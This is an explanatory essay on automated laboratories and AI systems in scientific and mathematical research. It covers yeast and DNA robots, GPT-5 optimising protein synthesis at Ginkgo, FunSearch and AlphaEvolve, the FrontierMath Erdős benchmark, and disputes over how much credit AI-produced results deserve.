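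*Genesis* calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. This claim comes from Adam's makers, but Adam did identify previously unknown functions of yeast genes. It could investigate only that type of question, because its model, databases and equipment were all specific to it. King's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* regards Adam as the forerunner of systems that reason about hypotheses, and Eve as that of laboratories that search efficiently for a better compound or recipe.

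Searches like Eve's spread through materials science. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) lists many examples, including a free-roaming robot that did a chemist's tasks and an agent called CAMEO that explored how a material's composition affects its structure and properties. The most famous is the A-Lab in Berkeley. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made about 40 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. People had chosen the targets from compounds that computers predicted would be stable. Software then proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

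A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automatic analysis unreliable and argued that many of the compounds were already known in a disordered form, in which atoms of different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The predictions had given each element its own positions, so a known material could be mistaken for a new one. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as planned, but if these critics are right, the A-Lab's analysis of the results was wrong, and faster robots would only have led to more mistaken claims.

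### The yeast system at Chalmers

King is also the senior author of a 2026 study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe a system that looks for links between nutrients and yeast's resistance to harmful chemicals. It works in five stages:

1. A program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns. It found 735 logic programs, which are rules that pick out a group of yeast strains, such as those that resist lithium poorly.
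2. A statistical model links these rules to the amino acids inside the cells. Strains that resist lithium poorly tend to contain little arginine, for example, which suggests that extra arginine might protect them. This stage produced 1,933 hypotheses.
3. Agents running on the language model GPT-4o draft several experiments, choose one and turn it into a file that machines can read.
4. Robots grow the yeast for 20 hours, measure its growth and prepare samples for a mass spectrometer, which measures the chemicals in the cells.
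5. Software checks whether the nutrient and the harmful chemical together changed growth more than their separate effects would predict.

Brunnsåker and colleagues assessed nine of the hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data they already had. Only one was right in every respect. Arginine built up inside the cells, made caffeine more harmful to them, and did so more strongly than a control amino acid. In two other cases, growth changed as predicted, but the added compound did not clearly build up in the cells as expected. The other six predictions about resistance failed. Extra arginine did not protect yeast from lithium, and lysine, which was predicted to make yeast more sensitive to very sugary liquid, protected it.

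Only one in nine was a complete success, but wrong predictions are common in research, and some of these led to useful results. The system had predicted that glutamate would make formic acid more harmful, but glutamate made it less harmful. A statistical model then ranked the chemicals in the treated cells by how well they predicted growth. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked chemical that the laboratory had in stock. In a new experiment, growth under formic acid was about 7 per cent better per millimolar of added aminoadipate than the separate effects of the two chemicals predicted.

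Brunnsåker and colleagues believe nobody had shown this protective effect before. They are cautious about the result because both chemicals are highly toxic on their own. If formic acid has almost stopped the yeast from growing, a second poison cannot slow growth much further, so the combination may look less harmful than expected even if neither chemical protects against the other.

People prepared the stock solutions, moved some plates between machines, carried files between computers that were not connected and checked each plan for safety. Most of this is routine work that better equipment could take over, unlike setting the scope of the research. King said in The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* that human scientists "remain essential for defining research priorities". Within the scope people set, the system still formed and tested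 hypotheses that no person had written.

### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, described in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives language-model agents control of a much wider range of equipment to make, copy and read DNA. Its most complex task, storing computer data in DNA, takes more than 9,300 hardware steps on over 20 instruments. *Demonstration of End-to-End Automation of DNA Data Storage* (Takahashi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) had already described a purpose-built device that automated this task, writing, storing and reading back five bytes. AutoDNA's contribution is that agents plan the procedure and write the code for general laboratory instruments.

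Wu and colleagues asked AutoDNA to find a way to build DNA strands with the highest possible yield, and then to minimise the time it took. Its agents took ideas from the literature, tried two washing liquids, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. Over four rounds, the yield per added DNA letter rose from 93.0 to 98.0 per cent. When the agents then tried to save time, the yield fell to 97.8 per cent and they stopped.

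Small gains matter here because errors multiply:

share of complete strands = (yield per letter)ⁿ

At a yield of 93 per cent per letter, only about 0.07 per cent of 100-letter strands are complete, compared with about 13 per cent at a yield of 98 per cent. In a separate check on an eight-letter sequence, the average yield was 97.7 per cent, comparable to what human scientists had achieved by hand.

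The hypotheses were basic, though. One agent proposed that the yield was low because the enzymatic reaction was inefficient, and another looked up factors that might affect it. A competent technician might troubleshoot a procedure this way. The work improved a method, which was all the user had asked for, but it didn't explain anything new about DNA.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks

The largest of these projects used OpenAI's GPT-5 and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues gave the model the goal of making a fluorescent protein more cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses lysate, a liquid from broken-up bacteria. Scientists add DNA that codes for the protein, along with salts, sugars and chemical building blocks, and the lysate makes the protein.

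GPT-5 designed recipes for plates with 384 small wells, and software rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed the recipes and measured how much protein each one made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next plates. Over six months it designed 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes. Further tests brought the total to about 36,000.

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, had reported. Jewett told Scientific American that this was "a pretty big deal". The cost per gram has two parts:

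cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

The Stanford recipe cost about $1,676 per litre and produced 2.4 grams of protein per litre, which is about $698 per gram. GPT-5's best recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre at about $422 per gram, so a litre must have cost about $1,283. The mixture became roughly a quarter cheaper per litre and made about a quarter more protein.

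GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the improvement. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the Stanford mixture, and Ginkgo's standard procedure used less of both in every reaction. On the published figures, these reductions explain roughly four fifths of the saving per litre, though GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that worked well with less lysate. After the third round, Smith and colleagues also improved the DNA and the preparation of the lysate, and gave the model internet access and the Stanford paper. Performance then jumped, but they did not test these changes separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

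GPT-5's notes give better evidence of its own contribution. Before it had seen the Stanford paper, it suggested adding several cheap ingredients, including ribose and potassium phosphate, that had been important to the Stanford group's savings. People bought the suggested ingredients that were commercially available, and several of them ended up in the best recipes.

The headline cost also comes from follow-up reactions that the researchers ran by hand in small tubes. They compared it with the Stanford group's published figures rather than testing that group's recipe at Ginkgo. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, their more sensitive test detected nine of them. The work produced a better recipe for one protein and possibly a starting point for others.

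Only two of the 480 plates that passed the software checks had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well received only glucose and ribose. The researchers had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail.

### PoLARIS and AutoLabs

PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University used it to brighten the glow of lead-free, plate-shaped crystals a few billionths of a metre thick. Each reaction took place in a tiny droplet flowing through the apparatus. After measuring the product, the system adjusted the ingredients, temperature or reaction time.

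The scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve. PoLARIS needed no hypothesis about why a recipe made brighter crystals, because a search algorithm can find a good recipe from measurements alone. An automated laboratory described in *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* also had a fixed target. After three rounds, it found a version of a DNA-copying enzyme that made 37 per cent fewer sequencing errors than a commercial one.

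AutoLabs does less of the science, but its tests show how hard it can be to run experiments on a robot. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed it to turn a chemist's request into instructions for a laboratory workstation called Big Kahuna. The paper *AutoLabs* places it among similar systems such as Coscientist, in which GPT-4 sent commands to laboratory equipment. According to R&D World, the researchers tested AutoLabs on five experiments, and the physical robot fully executed two. The final version wrote instructions that loaded successfully for four of the five, but the workstation still has to carry out the instructions after loading them.

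An expert who worked with AutoLabs improved its results considerably but still overlooked some errors, including a missing stirring speed and caps on the wrong plate. People without that expertise made the results worse when they answered its questions. Jiang et al. (2026), who developed a similar system called ProtoPilot, argue that instructions must not only be plausible but also keep the experiment's purpose, the quantities and each device's limits consistent from the written protocol to the robot.

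### How the robots got their skills

None of the seven systems relies on robot skills learned in simulation. Engineers built Adam for experiments on yeast growth, and PoLARIS moves liquid through a fixed apparatus. The Chalmers system runs on commercial liquid handlers and the control software that King's group used for Eve. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures for its robots, and Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 away from this work to focus it on the biology.

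AutoDNA comes closest to acquiring new skills for itself. One of its agents reads an instrument's manual and writes a set of simple commands for it, such as "set temperature" and "start". The agent then uses these commands to write the code for an experiment that another agent has planned. When Wu and colleagues took the commands away, the agent produced only an outline that no instrument could run. With the commands, it worked out that a tube needed a lid during heating and told the robot arm to close it. This ability came from a language model's knowledge of text and code, not from practice in a simulator.

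These laboratories avoid most of the problems of moving skills from simulation to robots. At Ginkgo, for example, every sample sits in a standard-size plate, and each cart holds one instrument with its own arm, so the robots do not have to recognise an unfamiliar bottle or find a tube on a crowded bench. Engineers also test on real equipment. AZoM reports that researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States first run new procedures on physical machines with water or other harmless liquids.

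Reliability is a good reason to work this way. AutoDNA's longest task has 9,300 steps. If the steps were equally reliable and failed independently, each would have to succeed about 99.993 per cent of the time for the task to have an even chance of finishing without an error. The ultrasound policy, one of the best examples of transfer from simulation, succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time. Machines that repeat one movement in one place can be far more reliable, and AutoDNA's software can also detect and correct some errors.

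These systems therefore support the claim that software can run an experimental cycle on a topic people have chosen, but they provide almost no evidence that simulated training can lead to laboratory work. General-purpose robots have done very little research so far. *The Prepared Mind*, an essay on laboratory automation, describes a humanoid that a drug company introduced in March 2025 as the first in a drug discovery laboratory. Its duties were to help with tours, let people attend remotely and collect training data.

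### Whether research needs a robot body

An AI system can do experimental research without a robot if people carry out its instructions. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a case in which scientists gave GPT-5 Pro data from their experiments on immune cells. The model proposed a mechanism that they had missed and suggested further experiments, including one in which adding the sugar mannose should reverse an effect. The scientists reported that its proposals held up in the laboratory and judged its contribution equal to a co-investigator's. This is one group's favourable account of a single case.

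An AI system can run experiments on robots that belong to another organisation. In a 2021 project described in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a company's software remotely controlled the robots in a government laboratory. The software improved a test of enzyme activity after trying only 7 per cent of the possible combinations. GPT-5 worked with Ginkgo's laboratory in much the same way, sending a file that described a plate and receiving a file of results. A contract laboratory with human technicians could have returned the same kind of file.

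*Position* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that an intelligent science laboratory requires both cognitive and embodied AI, meaning AI that reasons and AI that acts physically. The strongest practical reason is the amount of work. The 29,527 recipes at Ginkgo each had four copies, or about 118,000 wells. At one well a minute, a technician would need nearly 2,000 hours to fill them, about a full working year. The work would actually take much longer, since most wells needed many different ingredients. PoLARIS, which produces a new result every six minutes, would also lose much of its speed if it had to wait for a person each time.

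But these reasons to automate don't require a general-purpose robot, since the Ginkgo and PoLARIS robots show that fixed instruments can automate experiments. A general-purpose robot would be more useful when the experiments keep changing, because fixed equipment restricts which ideas a system can test. The Chalmers system was limited to effects that its laboratory could produce and measure, and its follow-up experiment used a chemical the laboratory already had. A person could order another chemical or improvise apparatus. A robot with general skills might eventually do the same, but so could a technician following the system's instructions.

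A body might also provide information that nobody thought to record. In the first rounds at Ginkgo, GPT-5 received only the amount of protein from each well. People found that some ingredients were forming solids, which made the robots' measurements less accurate. Later the researchers gave GPT-5 much more data, including liquid-handling errors and the batch numbers of ingredients. Cameras and other sensors could provide more data without a humanoid at the bench, but they would help less with tasks that depend on touch, such as judging whether a layer of tissue is about to tear.

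Access to experiments is therefore essential, but much of biology and chemistry does not require a robot trained in simulation. An AI system could reach the third step of the argument through people and contract laboratories even if the second step failed. The usual difficulty may be forming original hypotheses, which better robot arms would not help with. Two other systems, Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, propose biomedical hypotheses for people to test. In a commentary reported by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento observed that their confirmed hypotheses mostly recombined facts already in the literature.

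### Accidental discoveries

Some discoveries begin when somebody notices that an experiment has gone wrong. *The Prepared Mind* recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied the brains of anaesthetised cats in 1958. They showed the cats spots of light and listened for a response from single nerve cells, but found nothing for about a month. Then, as Hubel slid a glass slide into the projector, a cell fired rapidly in response to the faint shadow of the slide's edge. When they rotated the slide, the firing dropped. They had found that some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to lines at particular angles.

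An automated laboratory might never produce such an accident. Its machines would insert every slide the same way, and its software might discard the strange reading as an error. According to the essay, a field that hands bench work to robots may also train fewer scientists who can notice odd results, because they learn to do so through years of that work.

Laboratory machines can also fail without signaling an error. Michelle Lee, who runs the laboratory robotics company Medra AI, describes returning to an automated experiment and finding something growing in the negative control, the sample where nothing should grow. A good scientist would see at once that the whole run was suspect, but a program that reads only the other samples could report a success.

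Defenders of automation can reply that people also miss unexpected results, while a machine can record every sample and flag anything unusual. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 flagged in its early notes that identical recipes were giving very different results, with variation of more than 40 per cent on some plates. The researchers tested the ingredients and dispensing by hand and changed several solutions. Typical variation then fell to 17 per cent. *The Prepared Mind* also mentions SciLink, a system of AI agents designed to make serendipity part of automated materials research.

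The Chalmers system records unusual results even when it leaves them out of its analysis. For growth curves, it uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of a measurement from the middle one. The system excludes a measurement x if:

|x − median| > 3 × MAD

Suppose five wells give growth scores of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 30. The median is 10, and the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 20, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. The score of 30 is 20 MADs from the median, well over the limit of 3. The system would exclude that well and report the exclusion. This is usually sensible, because the well may contain a bubble or a contaminating microbe. If it contains a useful mutant instead, the report at least gives somebody a chance to find it.

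An automated system can record a surprising result without following it up. In the formic acid experiment, the biggest surprise came from alanine, an amino acid that the system had chosen as a control because it should have had no particular effect. Alanine almost cancelled the harm done by the acid, improving growth by 486 per cent relative to the separate effects. Brunnsåker and colleagues reported this effect, which may have a simple explanation such as extra nutrition, but their follow-up experiment tested aminoadipate. The anomaly was in the system's database, but the system chose its next experiment by ranking chemicals inside the cells and had no rule for pursuing a control that behaved unexpectedly.

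Hubel and Wiesel's discovery shows another limit. A machine could easily have flagged the burst of firing, but if its log described the stimulus only as "spot of light", the data would not have shown that the edge of the slide caused it. To find that out, the machine would have needed a camera on the projector or the ability to move the slide until the cell fired again. Engineers could give a laboratory both, and reserve some of its experiments for investigating anomalies. At Ginkgo, reserving a tenth of the plates would have set aside 48. Most of these would probably have been used on anomalies caused by bubbles, dirt and faulty dispensers, so the software would have needed a way to judge which surprises deserved a second plate.

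## Optimising a known objective versus making a discovery

GPT-5's work at Ginkgo had a number to beat, the cost of a gram of protein. There is no such number for deciding which odd result deserves a second plate. Research tasks differ in how much people supply before the system starts, and three cases are worth separating:

- **Improving a score.** People fix a set X of possible solutions and a score f. The system looks for the x in X with the best value of f(x). At Ginkgo, X contained the recipes that the robots could mix.
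- **Answering a posed question.** People state the question and agree on how to check an answer, but they can't list the possible answers. A mathematician who asks whether a conjecture is true doesn't know what a proof would look like.
- **Posing a new question.** The system decides what to ask, or changes the concepts in which people ask it. Hubel and Wiesel began by looking for the spots of light that excite a nerve cell and ended up asking about the angle of a line.

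Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, divided creativity in another way, into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity searches a conceptual space, a structured style of thought that people usually pick up from their culture or colleagues. Transformational creativity changes the space itself. Krenn and Champion (2026) take up this division in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, in an essay on what an artificial scientist would need.

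In the example of the enzyme that works near freezing, a chemist who protects it with an antifreeze protein from a fish combines two known things, and one who measures it at every temperature and salt level explores. A biologist who starts to treat an enzyme as a molecule that keeps shifting between many shapes, rather than one with a fixed shape, has transformed the space, because it now makes sense to ask how often the enzyme takes each shape.

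Boden's types describe what happens to the ideas, so they don't match the three cases one to one. Improving a score is mostly exploration, because X is fixed. Answering a posed question may require any of the three types. A new question can be quite modest. Asking whether the enzyme also works in seawater, for example, doesn't require a new concept.

The boundary between the cases is also gradual, because a system that only improves a score can produce something that changes a field. Mario Krenn's group writes programs that search for new physics experiments, and in 2017 it used this method to discover a new way of producing entanglement, a quantum link between particles. The physicists had to work out why the design worked, which usually takes them weeks, and could then use the idea elsewhere. The program had searched a fixed space, but people learned a new concept by studying its output.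 AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a target people had set long before, and it led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaGo's move 37 changed the theory of Go, although the program's only objective was to win.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve scores by writing computer programs. Both run a loop:

1. People write a verifier, which scores any candidate program, and a simple first candidate.
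2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes a new one.
3. The verifier runs the new program and scores the result. Programs that crash or break the rules drop out.
4. A database retains the high scorers, along with enough variety to stop the search from settling too early on one idea.
5. The loop returns to step 2.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Their best-known result concerns cap sets. A grid with eight coordinates, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. A cap set is a selection of these points with no three in a line. The largest known cap set in this grid had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

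The language model wrote a short function that gave every point a priority, and a fixed procedure added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. People can read a short function, and in a closely related problem the researchers noticed a symmetry in the code and used it to narrow their next search.

AlphaEvolve can rewrite much longer programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it recursively to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7² = 49.

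Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the method can be applied repeatedly to smaller blocks of a large matrix. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks five times, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs roughly 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own AI systems, which is relevant to the fourth step of the argument.

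### Why a cheap verifier matters

Most programs that a language model proposes are no improvement, and many don't work at all. This does little harm if checking is fast and exact. For any two points of a cap set, exactly one other point in the grid completes their line. Checking 512 points therefore takes 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 lookups, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. But there are more than 10⁷⁷⁸ ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 points. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) use the term "generator–verifier gap" for this difference in difficulty between finding a solution and checking it.

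Suppose one proposal in a million is an improvement. A computer that checks each proposal in a hundredth of a second can check a million in less than three hours. An expert who needed an hour for each would take about 500 working years.

When correct proposals are rare, most of those that pass an approximate check may be wrong, even if the check seldom errs. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is correct, and a judge accepts every correct proposal and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the judge accepts about 11, of which about 10 are wrong. A search that favours whatever the judge accepts will also drift towards the kinds of mistake the judge misses.

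Most open problems in mathematics have no generator–verifier gap of this sort, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out. They require proving a general statement, which no program can do by testing examples. Even when a problem requires finding an object that a program can check, the object may not exist. The makers of one earlier benchmark of such problems estimated that 10 to 40 per cent of them had no solution. In July 2026 they removed two problems because the checking programs might have rejected correct answers.

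People can check written proofs, but slowly. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. First Proof is a test made up of research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. For its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and sent the 39 resulting proofs to thirty referees, with two or three referees for each proof. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. Referees have to repeat this work for each new system. However, they could also judge whether a proof was original and well explained, which no verifier in FunSearch does.

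Once somebody has translated a statement into Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a computer can check every step of a proposed proof, however long. This makes it easy to verify answers to posed questions as well as improvements in a score, at least in mathematics.

Lean can't check that the formal translation of a problem means what people intended. Left to Solve, a website that a French engineering student launched in November 2026, lets anyone set an AI agent to work on open problems. Within days it listed 2,616 as solved. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that the site has a separate category for valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, and that many of the other problems concern obscure number sequences.

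### FrontierMath Erdős

Announcements of AI solutions to open problems usually leave out the failures, the cost and the amount of human help. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, designed a benchmark to report all three. Bloom maintains a website of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. From 652 that were still open, he chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a person had found it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

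The result was 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without internet access or human guidance, but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checked that the model had proved exactly the right statement and had added no assumptions.

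A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch had underestimated Astra's prices, so its attempts ran with nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded one solution that cost $405.

They also made further attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with more money. These brought the total to five.

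| Subject of the conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| Trees inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates of networks that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

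The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Astra tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each and solved none, so its successes seem to depend more on the problem than on luck.

The conjecture about sums concerns sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The sixteen subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have sixteen different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}. For a set of n numbers with this property and largest number N, Erdős asked how small the ratio N/2ⁿ can be. It is 8/16 = 0.5 for the first set and 7/16, or about 0.44, for the second. In 1931, he conjectured that the ratio could never get arbitrarily close to zero. The best construction had reached about 0.22 before Astra proved the conjecture false.

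Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the same 68 conjectures, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, a quarter of the set in about two months. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Most of the additional solutions were found outside the fixed budget, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

In each of these successes, the AI system answered a question that people had posed. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, and that in much research finding the right question is harder.

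### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts concern 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI presents them as new results on open problems and promises to improve their quality in future releases.

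International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9 per cent, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct results that it thought minor, and some of those it published may be wrong.

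Verification is still incomplete. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in one, on which the other two relied. It revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without Lean versions. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed on as well.

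Even a valid Lean proof can leave readers unsure how a problem was solved. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. Mathematicians who study the paper to learn how the problem was solved may therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

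The model may have posed a few of the questions in the October release itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested this because some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of its own questions, though posing a narrow variant of a known problem is much less than developing a new concept.

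### The disputed enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen disputed how much of the discovery was Claude's. The group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

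Both accounts can be true, because a model can help with a discovery that is mostly other people's work. How to divide the credit depends on whether Claude would have found the system without the group's findings, and whether the group would have reached the same conclusion at about the same time without Claude. If neither would have, both contributions were necessary, and it makes little sense to assign the model a percentage of the credit. If the group already had the essential idea, Claude may only have confirmed or rephrased it.

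A full record of the conversations would show who first stated each idea, but not what Claude could have done alone. Testing that would require giving the same question to a copy of the model that had never received the group's findings.

Mathematicians have had similar disputes. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. However, experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

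Some of the credit is easier to assign because people declare their use of AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution. These figures rely on the human authors' own judgements, and nobody knows how many used AI without mentioning it.

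### Whether models only recombine what they learned

Critics argue that because a language model learns from text that people wrote, everything it produces rearranges human ideas. In their view, a proof may be new as a whole, but every part has a human source, and the model's only advantage is that it can draw on more of the literature than any person and try far more combinations. If so, AI systems could clear a large backlog of problems that existing ideas can solve. Progress would then slow, because somebody would have to supply the next concept.

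Much of the 2026 mathematics fits this description. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a page can be exactly one unit apart. Breaking Math's *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?* describes the proof as a surprising recombination of existing ideas that turned a geometry question into a number theory question. According to an analysis in Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, the 722 manuscripts cite Osamu Fujino of Kyoto University more than anyone else, 120 times across 37 manuscripts.

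OpenAI's October proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is an even clearer case. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, said Balaban's programme had faced no obvious obstacle, only great complication. He believes that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof in November, but the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, disputes that it solves half of the official problem and finds "little in the way of the new ideas" that the subject needs.

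The usual reply to the objection that models only recombine existing ideas is that people do too. This is correct, and in formal mathematics it is true by construction, because every Lean proof combines the same few axioms and rules, whoever writes it. The objection therefore can't show that machines lack something people have unless it means that models can produce only combinations close to the ones they have seen.

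Read that way, the objection does not fit the conjectures that turned out to be false. Experts had expected a square grid to be roughly the best arrangement for unit distances. The model instead built a lattice in a higher dimension and projected it onto the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke called this construction "totally different". Will Sawin has since improved on the construction. Astra likewise refuted Erdős's conjecture about sums and his suspicion about almost two-colourable networks, and Lean confirms both results. A system that only echoed its sources would have tried to prove what they expected. Memory cannot explain these results either, because the literature contained no solution.

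But a surprising answer does not have to contain a new concept. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Astra's argument about networks as elementary. They warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to known methods, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might have settled the matter. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize such problems partly because a solution would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent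 mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

This is the best reply so far to the claim that models can solve only neglected or minor problems. It answers the recombination objection less decisively. Tao's second possibility, a new connection, is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, and mathematicians have yet to extract the ideas from the code. Alpöge's contribution is unclear. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had also written most of a 900-page proof that mathematicians are still checking, so human mathematics may already have been close to the result. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, called the result largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article.

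The results of 2026 therefore refute the claim that models can't go beyond what people have already worked out. They leave open whether a model can transform a conceptual space. Good evidence that one can would be a definition that a model introduced unprompted and that mathematicians then adopted because it made other problems easier.

### Understanding, surprise and novelty

Krenn and Champion want to turn the aims of a good scientist into quantities that a program can compute, without assuming that the scientist is human. The first of their ten questions is what understanding means. They start from a proposal by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who understands gases knows, without first working out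 the pressure, that a sealed can will swell in a fire.

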